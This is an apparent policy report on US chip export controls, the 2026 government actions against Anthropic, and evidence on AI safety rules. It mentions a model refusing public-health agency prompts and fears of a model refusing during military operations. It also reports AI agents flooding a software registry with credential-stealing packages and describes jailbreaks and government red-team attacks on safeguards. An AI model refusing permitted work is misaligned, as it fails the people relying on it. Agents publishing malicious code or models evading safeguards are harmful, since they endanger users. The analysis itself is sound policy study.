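Critics of the controls can quote the officials who designed them. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan rejected the old policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors. For technologies such as advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He added that the controls on Russia had shown how such measures could "impose costs on adversaries" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

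CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) treats the policy of keeping the largest possible lead over China as a major change. The United States had previously blocked exports that were likely to have military uses or would eliminate its advantage in technology with possible military uses. The newer policy has no natural stopping point, because any improvement in China's chips narrows the gap. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* concludes that the measures were meant to dramatically slow, "if not freeze", Chinese development.

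Sullivan would probably not have accepted the distinction between security and leadership. In his speech, he called leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy "a national security imperative", and the controls on Russia were a response to an invasion. But his inclusion of clean energy shows that his idea of security covered economic growth as well as weapons.

The Trump administration has used similar language. The January 2026 rule, which loosened the controls, begins with the need to maintain American "technological superiority". When BIS tightened them in November, the Republican chairman of the House China committee said the new rule would keep chips out of ill-intentioned hands and "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

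### Where the two readings come apart

For people who mainly fear the Chinese army, controls aimed at China as a rival also target the danger. Restrictions on Chinese buyers are therefore weak evidence of whether safety or the desire to lead matters more. Cases where those two purposes would produce different rules are more useful.

The diffusion rule would have capped chip exports even to countries that threaten nobody, such as Switzerland, Poland and Portugal. US officials feared that chips would be diverted through third countries, and the suspicions about Megaspeed suggest that this fear was reasonable in some places. But to exceed the caps, data-centre companies would have had to follow US rules on outbound investment and technology supply chains as well as keep the chips secure. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed described this as voluntarily accepting American jurisdiction.

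November's rule raises the same issue on a smaller scale. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in the same city without one. The exemption has a security basis, because BIS can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage unrelated to smuggling.

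The limit on H200 sales to China is better evidence of a desire to lead. Exporters may send China up to half as many H200s as American customers have received, so the limit rises whenever Americans buy more. A limit designed around danger would instead set a fixed amount of computing power. If American customers have received a million H200s, China may receive 500,000. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips could together complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size used for today's leading models, in about two months. The conditions also do not require Chinese buyers to test the models they train for dangerous abilities.

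Of the other conditions, the ban on military users and the security checks address hazards, while those protecting American orders and factory capacity are industrial policy.

### Licences for money and diplomacy

If controls exist to prevent harm, the government should not sell exemptions from them. A payment of 25 per cent does not make an H200 less useful to a weapons designer, and it gives the government a reason to approve sales, since it would collect $2.5 billion on $10 billion of exports.

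American law seems to reflect this concern. The statute behind the controls forbids charging a fee to process a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration therefore used an import tariff for the H200. Chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for testing and incur a 25 per cent tariff before going on to China. The January rule does not mention payment, but it makes the tariff possible by requiring the chips to pass through the United States.

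The administration has also held back controls for diplomatic reasons. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on certain lists, including the Entity List, which made the restrictions harder to evade through a subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put the change on hold that November, after Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce in which China suspended new limits on rare-earth exports.

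In June 2026, Reuters reported that the committee responsible for the Entity List had voted in 2025 to add DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the Commerce Department had not acted. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes the delay to a wish to avoid friction with Beijing. According to Qi (2026) in the Chinese outlet Guancha, one of Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had been trying to keep Chinese companies off the list since late 2025. Philip Luck of CSIS, an American think tank, told Reuters that no company had been added since October 2025, the longest gap in more than ten years.

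These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and BIS said only that it regularly uses the Entity List among many other tools. But the gap in the list is public and consistent with what the sources said. China's foreign ministry accuses the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies (Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026)). That accusation is easier to believe when officials identify a company as a security risk and then, for the sake of trade talks, take no action against it.

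Defenders can reply that diplomacy is part of security too. American arms manufacturers need Chinese minerals, so a government might reasonably postpone a modest restriction to keep them coming. The administration has not avoided every confrontation. That same June, it added companies to a separate list of firms linked to China's military. China responded by banning exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). Beijing cited national security and non-proliferation, and said in a separate statement that the ban was a reaction to the American list. Both governments evidently use export controls to bargain while describing them as security measures.

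The critics' theory doesn't explain the trades well either. A government that wanted the largest possible lead would not let its main rival buy H200s in return for a quarter of the sale price. The sales could still serve another kind of dominance, since Lutnick has argued that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. But that contradicts Sullivan's version. The purpose of the controls seems to have shifted gradually from security to staying ahead, and from 2025 the government also seems to have used them to bargain for money and minerals.

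The timing of the November rule points to domestic politics too. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* (The Information) suggests the rule could help the department answer its critics. Oddly, the department's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), stresses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

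### How much the controls hold China back

China still has much less computing power than the United States. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less computing with the same amount of electricity.

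The gap is what one would expect if the controls were working, especially those on chipmaking equipment, which limit how many good chips Chinese factories can produce. But Huawei would probably be behind Nvidia even without the controls. Comparing two sites also leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or obtain illegally.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so this would equal roughly a million H100s. This is a single estimate of a hidden trade, and it could be far off. If it is even half right, the controls have made computing power more expensive and less convenient for Chinese companies without cutting them off.

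SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, which suggests the rental loophole was large and that closing it matters. The firm expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models in China and run them abroad.

Chinese companies are also switching to domestic chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training is harder to move to a new chip than answering users' questions, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, so this does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia at the frontier. Still, each such switch makes American controls less effective.

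Critics say the controls caused this by giving Huawei a captive market. The controls probably sped it up, but China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, seven years before the first of these rules. If Chinese companies buy H200s in large numbers and Huawei's sales fall, Lutnick's case for selling them will look stronger, although China will also have more computing power for the uses the 2022 rule was meant to prevent.

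## The US government's actions against Anthropic in 2026

The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026, both times citing national security. In February and March it cut the company off from military work, and in June it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The episodes are unusually good evidence of how officials use their power over AI companies, because one of them led to lawsuits that put the government's reasons on record.

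### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Throughout, Anthropic's terms forbade two military uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history, which neither side disputes, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

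In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for AI's abilities. Thayer (2026) makes the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful military uses.

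On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" and gave the company three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that it was essential to national security.

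Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. According to Chatham House, no American company had received that label before.

### Two laws and two rulings

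Anthropic had to go to a different court under each law. In San Francisco, on 26 March, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction that suspended the measures while the case continued. She thought Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had retaliated against its speech and denied it a fair hearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The government appealed a week later.

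Lin's final ruling of 27 August went further. The government's only justification for its three measures was a four-page memorandum, written after two of them had been taken. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into models it had already delivered, but the evidence showed that Anthropic had no such access. The government also later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The only remaining justification was a loss of trust, which officials said was because Anthropic had criticised them in the press.

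Lin also found that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential. Right after the ban, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with the company and told it "we are very close here".

Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation because it was reluctant to do so during a war. It weighed military needs against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026),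 the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation.

Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law covers suppliers who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile actors. The majority held that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion. On the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. A drone maker might count as a risk for openly selling drones that will not fly near airports. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)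 warns contractors about this. It comes from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case.

The Pentagon's fear has some basis. A company can limit what a model does without a back door by training the next version to refuse certain requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic helped solve the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice, but a refusal during a battle could be much more serious.

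That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not explain why a contractor that used Claude to write payroll software for a supermarket should have had to stop. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic is therefore the best evidence that the government wanted to punish the company.

The litigation is unfinished. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases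 since 2018. In the San Francisco case, Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal against the August ruling.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). But Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott. Even if Anthropic wins completely in court, it might not regain much military business. MeriTalk reports that by June the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google.

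### From voluntary review to a recall

The June events began with a much milder measure, the executive order Trump signed on 2 June asking developers to submit new models for voluntary government testing. Chatham House reports that industry lobbying cut the review period from 90 days to 30, even though the testing was voluntary.

The order directed several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop classified tests to determine which models to review and how dangerous they are. Lau and colleagues say the 30 days end before a developer gives a model to "trusted partners", while Chatham House says they end before general release. Under Chatham House's account, dozens of companies might already be using a model while the government was still testing it.

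On 10 June, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for a government power to block dangerous models. Two days later, the government in effect blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the public. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards) that made Fable 5 reveal weaknesses in websites. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about it. Officials asked Amodei to withdraw both models, and he refused, arguing that one narrow jailbreak did not justify it.

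The Commerce Department then issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic had no way to identify foreign users in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

According to Lau and colleagues, White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. On 26 June the government let about 100 American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the directive. By then Anthropic had blocked the particular jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company failed to keep its commitments.

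OpenAI faced similar pressure at the end of the month. It had not planned to restrict its new GPT-5.6 models, but at the White House's request it initially released them only to a small group of organisations that the White House had vetted. Sam Altman told staff in a leaked memo that this was not the company's "preferred" method.

### Evidence of a safety motive

The government had good reason to act quickly when it heard that Fable 5's safeguards had failed, particularly after Anthropic declined to. Mythos Preview, the earlier model that had broken into AISI's small test network, also found more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in a single month. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities and hundreds of millions of users, and its safeguards were the main protection against their using it for hacking.

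Amazon, which gave the warning, was also unlikely to want to harm Anthropic. It is one of Anthropic's main backers, so it stood to lose money if the government stopped Anthropic from selling its best models. The two companies compete too, but a company looking for an advantage over its rivals would probably not target one it had invested in.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 is the best evidence against a purely personal vendetta. The White House limited who could use OpenAI's new models even while the Pentagon was replacing Claude with OpenAI's products. The government first made requests to both companies. OpenAI agreed and Anthropic did not, which may explain why only Anthropic received an order. The government also lifted that order once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, although the company had not dropped its lawsuits or its limits on military use.

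Critics doubted that the jailbreak was serious. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, cites the security executive Katie Moussouris, who thought the information Fable 5 revealed was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. Anthropic said other public models carried the same risk. No independent evaluator had the job of checking that claim, though one could have done so in a few days by trying the same requests on those models.

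### Evidence of a power motive

The government had published no rule on how serious a jailbreak had to be before officials would act. The public learned of the directive from Anthropic, not the Commerce Department. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's AI Action Plan, said the administration's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Ball was not neutral, since he was about to join OpenAI and had supported Anthropic in court, but the government's shift from demanding perfect safeguards to accepting one repair fits his description.

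The conflict over military use also makes it harder to assume that the government acted in good faith, because by June Lin had already found that the administration had probably retaliated against Anthropic. Meanwhile, the NSA kept access to Mythos under a waiver, and Anthropic engineers reportedly helped it use the model against foreign adversaries. This arrangement fits a belief that Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands much better than it fits the Pentagon's claim that nobody could trust Anthropic.

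A user's nationality was a poor guide to how dangerous they were. If the jailbreak worked, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one, while the directive shut out hospitals and security agencies in allied countries. The decision to restrict foreigners may have been partly legal, because export controls are designed for that purpose and officials had few other ways to act fast. But that does not explain why officials could vet 100 American organisations in two weeks but no allied governments.

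Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the directive made Anthropic cut America's allies off from AI they depend on, a week after Trump's national security memorandum, NSPM-11, insisted that no supplier should be able to do this to the United States. Ball noted that the same administration had loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China.

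The directive gave allied governments a reason to depend less on American AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, counts 46 countries that are putting public money into about 135 projects to develop their own AI. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, compares the directive's damage to American companies' reputation with the damage from those revelations. If allies turn to less cautious developers, or to Chinese open-weight models, the directive may reduce safety as well as trust.

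The evidence suggests different motives for the two episodes. Punishment explains the contractor boycott better than any security concern does. The June directive more likely began with a real worry about hacking, but officials handled it as a private negotiation in which they could change the terms. Their treatment of OpenAI makes it less likely that they were only taking revenge, and more likely that they wanted to decide for themselves who could use the best models. Representative Lori Trahan described this as deciding "company by company", without law, process or oversight.

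### What a lawful process would require

Groups that rarely agree on regulation objected to the government's conduct in similar terms. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic in San Francisco with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. On the June directive, EFF asked for rules that respond to real risks, burden people no more than necessary and treat companies even-handedly. Frazier, writing for Cato, called for public disclosure, advance notice, legal authority and equal treatment of like cases. Anthropic wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department for its legal basis and timetable for restoring access.

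The table compares these demands with the June directive.

| Requirement | Who wanted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clear legal authority | Frazier, Anthropic, House members | The department used export rules that may not cover access to an AI model |
| Rules known in advance | Frazier, Anthropic | No published standard for jailbreaks |
| Technical evidence | EFF, Anthropic | A real report of a jailbreak, but no public assessment of how much it mattered |
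| Equal treatment | EFF, Frazier | An order for Anthropic, a later request to OpenAI, and nothing comparable for other developers |
| No unnecessary burden | EFF | All users lost both models, although one new safeguard later blocked the jailbreak |
| A route to restoring access | House members | Two weeks of negotiation over changing terms |

The directive's legal authority is in doubt because export rules deal with sending a particular item or piece of information to a known recipient, while a chatbot produces new answers for millions of strangers. Legion LegalTech, a company with developers in Canada, sued, but the government lifted the directive before any court decided whether the rules cover a chatbot's answers.

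The weak point in EFF's argument is its suggestion that Mythos might be only a modest improvement on existing technology, which is hard to reconcile with the British test results. EFF was right that others were catching up, since OpenAI's models beat a much harder test within months. But that supports applying the same limits to every model with similar abilities, and EFF's position allows for limited rules of this kind.

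### What this means for a power to block models

Opponents of regulation can cite the government's actions in 2026 as proof that officials would abuse a power to block models. Yann LeCun blamed Amodei's warnings for the directive and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." But the government blocked Fable 5 without any law designed for that purpose. The lack of such a law did not protect Anthropic, because officials could still use procurement and export powers that Congress had granted to address other problems.

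A new law would therefore need to specify when officials may still use those older powers. Otherwise the government could avoid the law's hearings and evidence requirements by sending another export directive.

Delay is a problem for developers as well as for the government. Anthropic sued over the supply chain designation on 9 March and won an injunction 17 days later, and the judge then delayed it by a week. The June directive lasted 18 days. If Anthropic had sued on 12 June and the court had taken as long, the directive would have ended before the injunction took effect. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional suspensions would have allowed a ban as long as June's, so the fast hearing it offers would protect developers more than the 45-day limit.

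Requiring a court order first, as Anthropic's draft bill does, has the opposite weakness, because a model with broken safeguards might stay online while lawyers argued. Letting officials act alone for a few weeks is a reasonable compromise for new models, because a delayed launch disrupts customers little. Withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people use is much more disruptive, so officials should have to persuade a judge within a few days.

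The two supply chain rulings also show that a right to go to court may offer little protection by itself. Lin looked closely at whether officials actually feared sabotage. The Washington majority held that judges owed the Defense Department "more deference" on national security, and read an ambiguous definition in the department's favour. If Congress wants courts to be a real check, it should define the danger narrowly, require evidence from a test that others can repeat, and tell judges not to accept the government's claims without examining them. It could also forbid officials to count a company's public criticism or its refusal of a contract as evidence of risk.

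A published scale for rating jailbreaks would also help. Anthropic is developing one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If it had existed in June, the argument over Fable 5 might have been about how to rate one finding. But companies that write the scale also influence when a government may stop them, so a public body should set the level at which a model must be taken offline.

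## Whether the rules reduce harm

A safety rule reduces harm only if companies comply with it, compliance changes their conduct, and the new conduct makes people safer. Most of the evidence is about compliance, some is about conduct, and very little is about harm.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has one of the longest records of any AI rule. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

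The audits report impact ratios. If a tool passes 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. American employers conventionally treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But the city's law doesn't forbid tools with low ratios. It relies on publicity, in the hope that applicants will avoid biased employers and that employers will choose fairer tools.

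*Null Compliance* (2024) examined whether employers had published audits and notices. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this themselves, so two companies with identical software can disagree about whether the law applies to them. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said it did not. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that has no such tool.

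Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits are below 0.8. But auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Keeping it private may be rational, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a bad ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Metaxa (2025) found 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months, which is few for a city of more than eight million people.

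Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's review of the two years to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

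The law changed some employers' conduct. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes companies that became more cautious about the tools, and one company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, since human reviewers can also be biased and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for their decisions. Nobody knows whether the law has increased or reduced discrimination in the city.

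Researchers could learn more by sending employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, both in New York and in cities without such a law. Now would be a good time to start, because enforcement is changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that its commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

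### Four months of enforcement in Europe

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

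So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). By late November the AI Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The answers could be the first official evidence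 of changed conduct, if the Commission publishes them.

No fine or order to withdraw a model is publicly known, which is unsurprising after four months. The regulation on how the Commission evaluates models and imposes fines took effect only on 10 August. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter described by Uuk, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, such as how much computing power a model used.

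The duty to report serious incidents has much the same flaw as New York's law. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but it did not formally report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

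It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke the law. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. The Act may also not cover a model that a company has never put on the EU market, and the main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. A developer that doesn't report an incident may therefore be violating the Act, or the Act may not cover the incident.

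There is even less evidence that the rest of the Act has reduced harm. It has banned practices such as social scoring since February 2025, but national authorities do much of the enforcement, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was. The rules for high-risk AI systems can't have reduced any harm yet, because the EU has postponed them until at least December 2027.

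### California's missing reports

California's SB 53 is the American law most likely to produce evidence about dangerous incidents, but it did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, and LawAI points out that the same condition applies to the theft of a model's weights. A developer that has to report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain" description. The law doesn't let the state demand a technical investigation or warn other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

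No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. The public will see only yearly totals of incident reports, and a low total could mean that the models were safe or that the law's definition of an incident excluded most of what went wrong.

California has begun to fix this. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In the same order, he asked for a new definition of reportable incidents that would cover a case like Hugging Face. In November his office announced next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

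### Chatbots, children and sexual deepfakes

The evidence of changed conduct is better for harms that people can see. In November 2025 Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with them. Bereaved parents had sued it, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered it and six other companies to explain how they protected children, and California had just passed its law on companion chatbots. Character.AI acted before that law took effect, so the lawsuits probably mattered at least as much as the legislation.

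It is harder to say whether teenagers are safer. Some will have lied about their age or moved to another chatbot. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will be useful, but the number of referrals could rise either because more users are in distress or because the chatbots have become better at detecting it.

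Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. X restricted the feature in the middle of January, but Reuters journalists could still get such images from Grok in early February.

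X changed its conduct within weeks, much faster than any developer has responded to a law on frontier models. The pressure came mainly from older laws on online safety and sexual images, and from governments that could block it from their markets. The EU has since added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or depict child abuse. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so there are no results yet. Researchers could repeat the early 2026 estimate of the number of images to see whether the ban makes a difference.

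### What government testing has fixed

The clearest evidence that governments can make frontier models safer comes from voluntary testing. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described what British and American government institutes had found in the companies' systems.

The British institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the company released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI says it changed the product or retrained its filters in response to some of them. The American institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

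Anthropic let both institutes test early versions of the filters that protect its models. One of their attacks encoded harmful requests in a way the filters did not recognise. Anthropic says it redesigned the system to block that whole class of attack.

These are the companies' own accounts, and they don't include how many of the reported weaknesses remained. But the British institute has published its own measurement, which is consistent with them. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They still succeeded against every system they tested. Safeguards that take experts a working day to defeat will stop casual misuse, but probably not a determined group.

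Because the testing was voluntary, these cases are evidence that outside testing works, but not that legal duties do. A law would matter most where a developer refuses testing or disagrees with the findings. The only prominent example is the jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, which Anthropic blocked while a government order kept the model offline. Amazon's researchers, not a government institute, gave the warning in that case.

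### How a weak rule can lower safety

Companies can also comply with a rule but behave worse than before. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen when one company creates a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use.

In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number. The creator makes the model safe up to some level, and then the adapter can add more. Both share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each pays for the safety it adds, and the cost grows with the square of the amount:

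creator's profit = creator's share of revenue − c₀ × (safety the creator adds)²

adapter's profit = adapter's share of revenue − c₁ × (safety the adapter adds)²

Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns 4, the two companies split this equally, and both cost factors are 1. Without any rule, each company adds 1 unit, because adding any more would cost it more than the 2 per unit it receives. The product's safety is then 2.

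Now suppose a regulator requires the adapter's finished product to reach 1.8. The creator realises that the adapter will have to reach 1.8 whatever the creator does, and that the adapter can still make a small profit by doing all the work. So the creator adds nothing:

| Minimum safety required | Creator adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
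| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 from the adapter only | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 from the creator, 2.4 from the adapter | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The weak rule makes the product less safe and costs the adapter most of its profit, while the creator earns slightly more. With a minimum for both, the creator can no longer leave the work to the adapter. Both earn more than they would without a rule, because each benefits from safety that the other would otherwise have had no reason to pay for. A minimum of 2.4 for the adapter alone would also produce a safety level of 2.4, but the creator could leave so much of the work to the adapter that the adapter would make almost no profit.

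Laufer and colleagues also simulated a version with one creator and three adapters, in which companies chose levels of both performance and safety. Regulating only the adapters lowered safety in two of the three uses.

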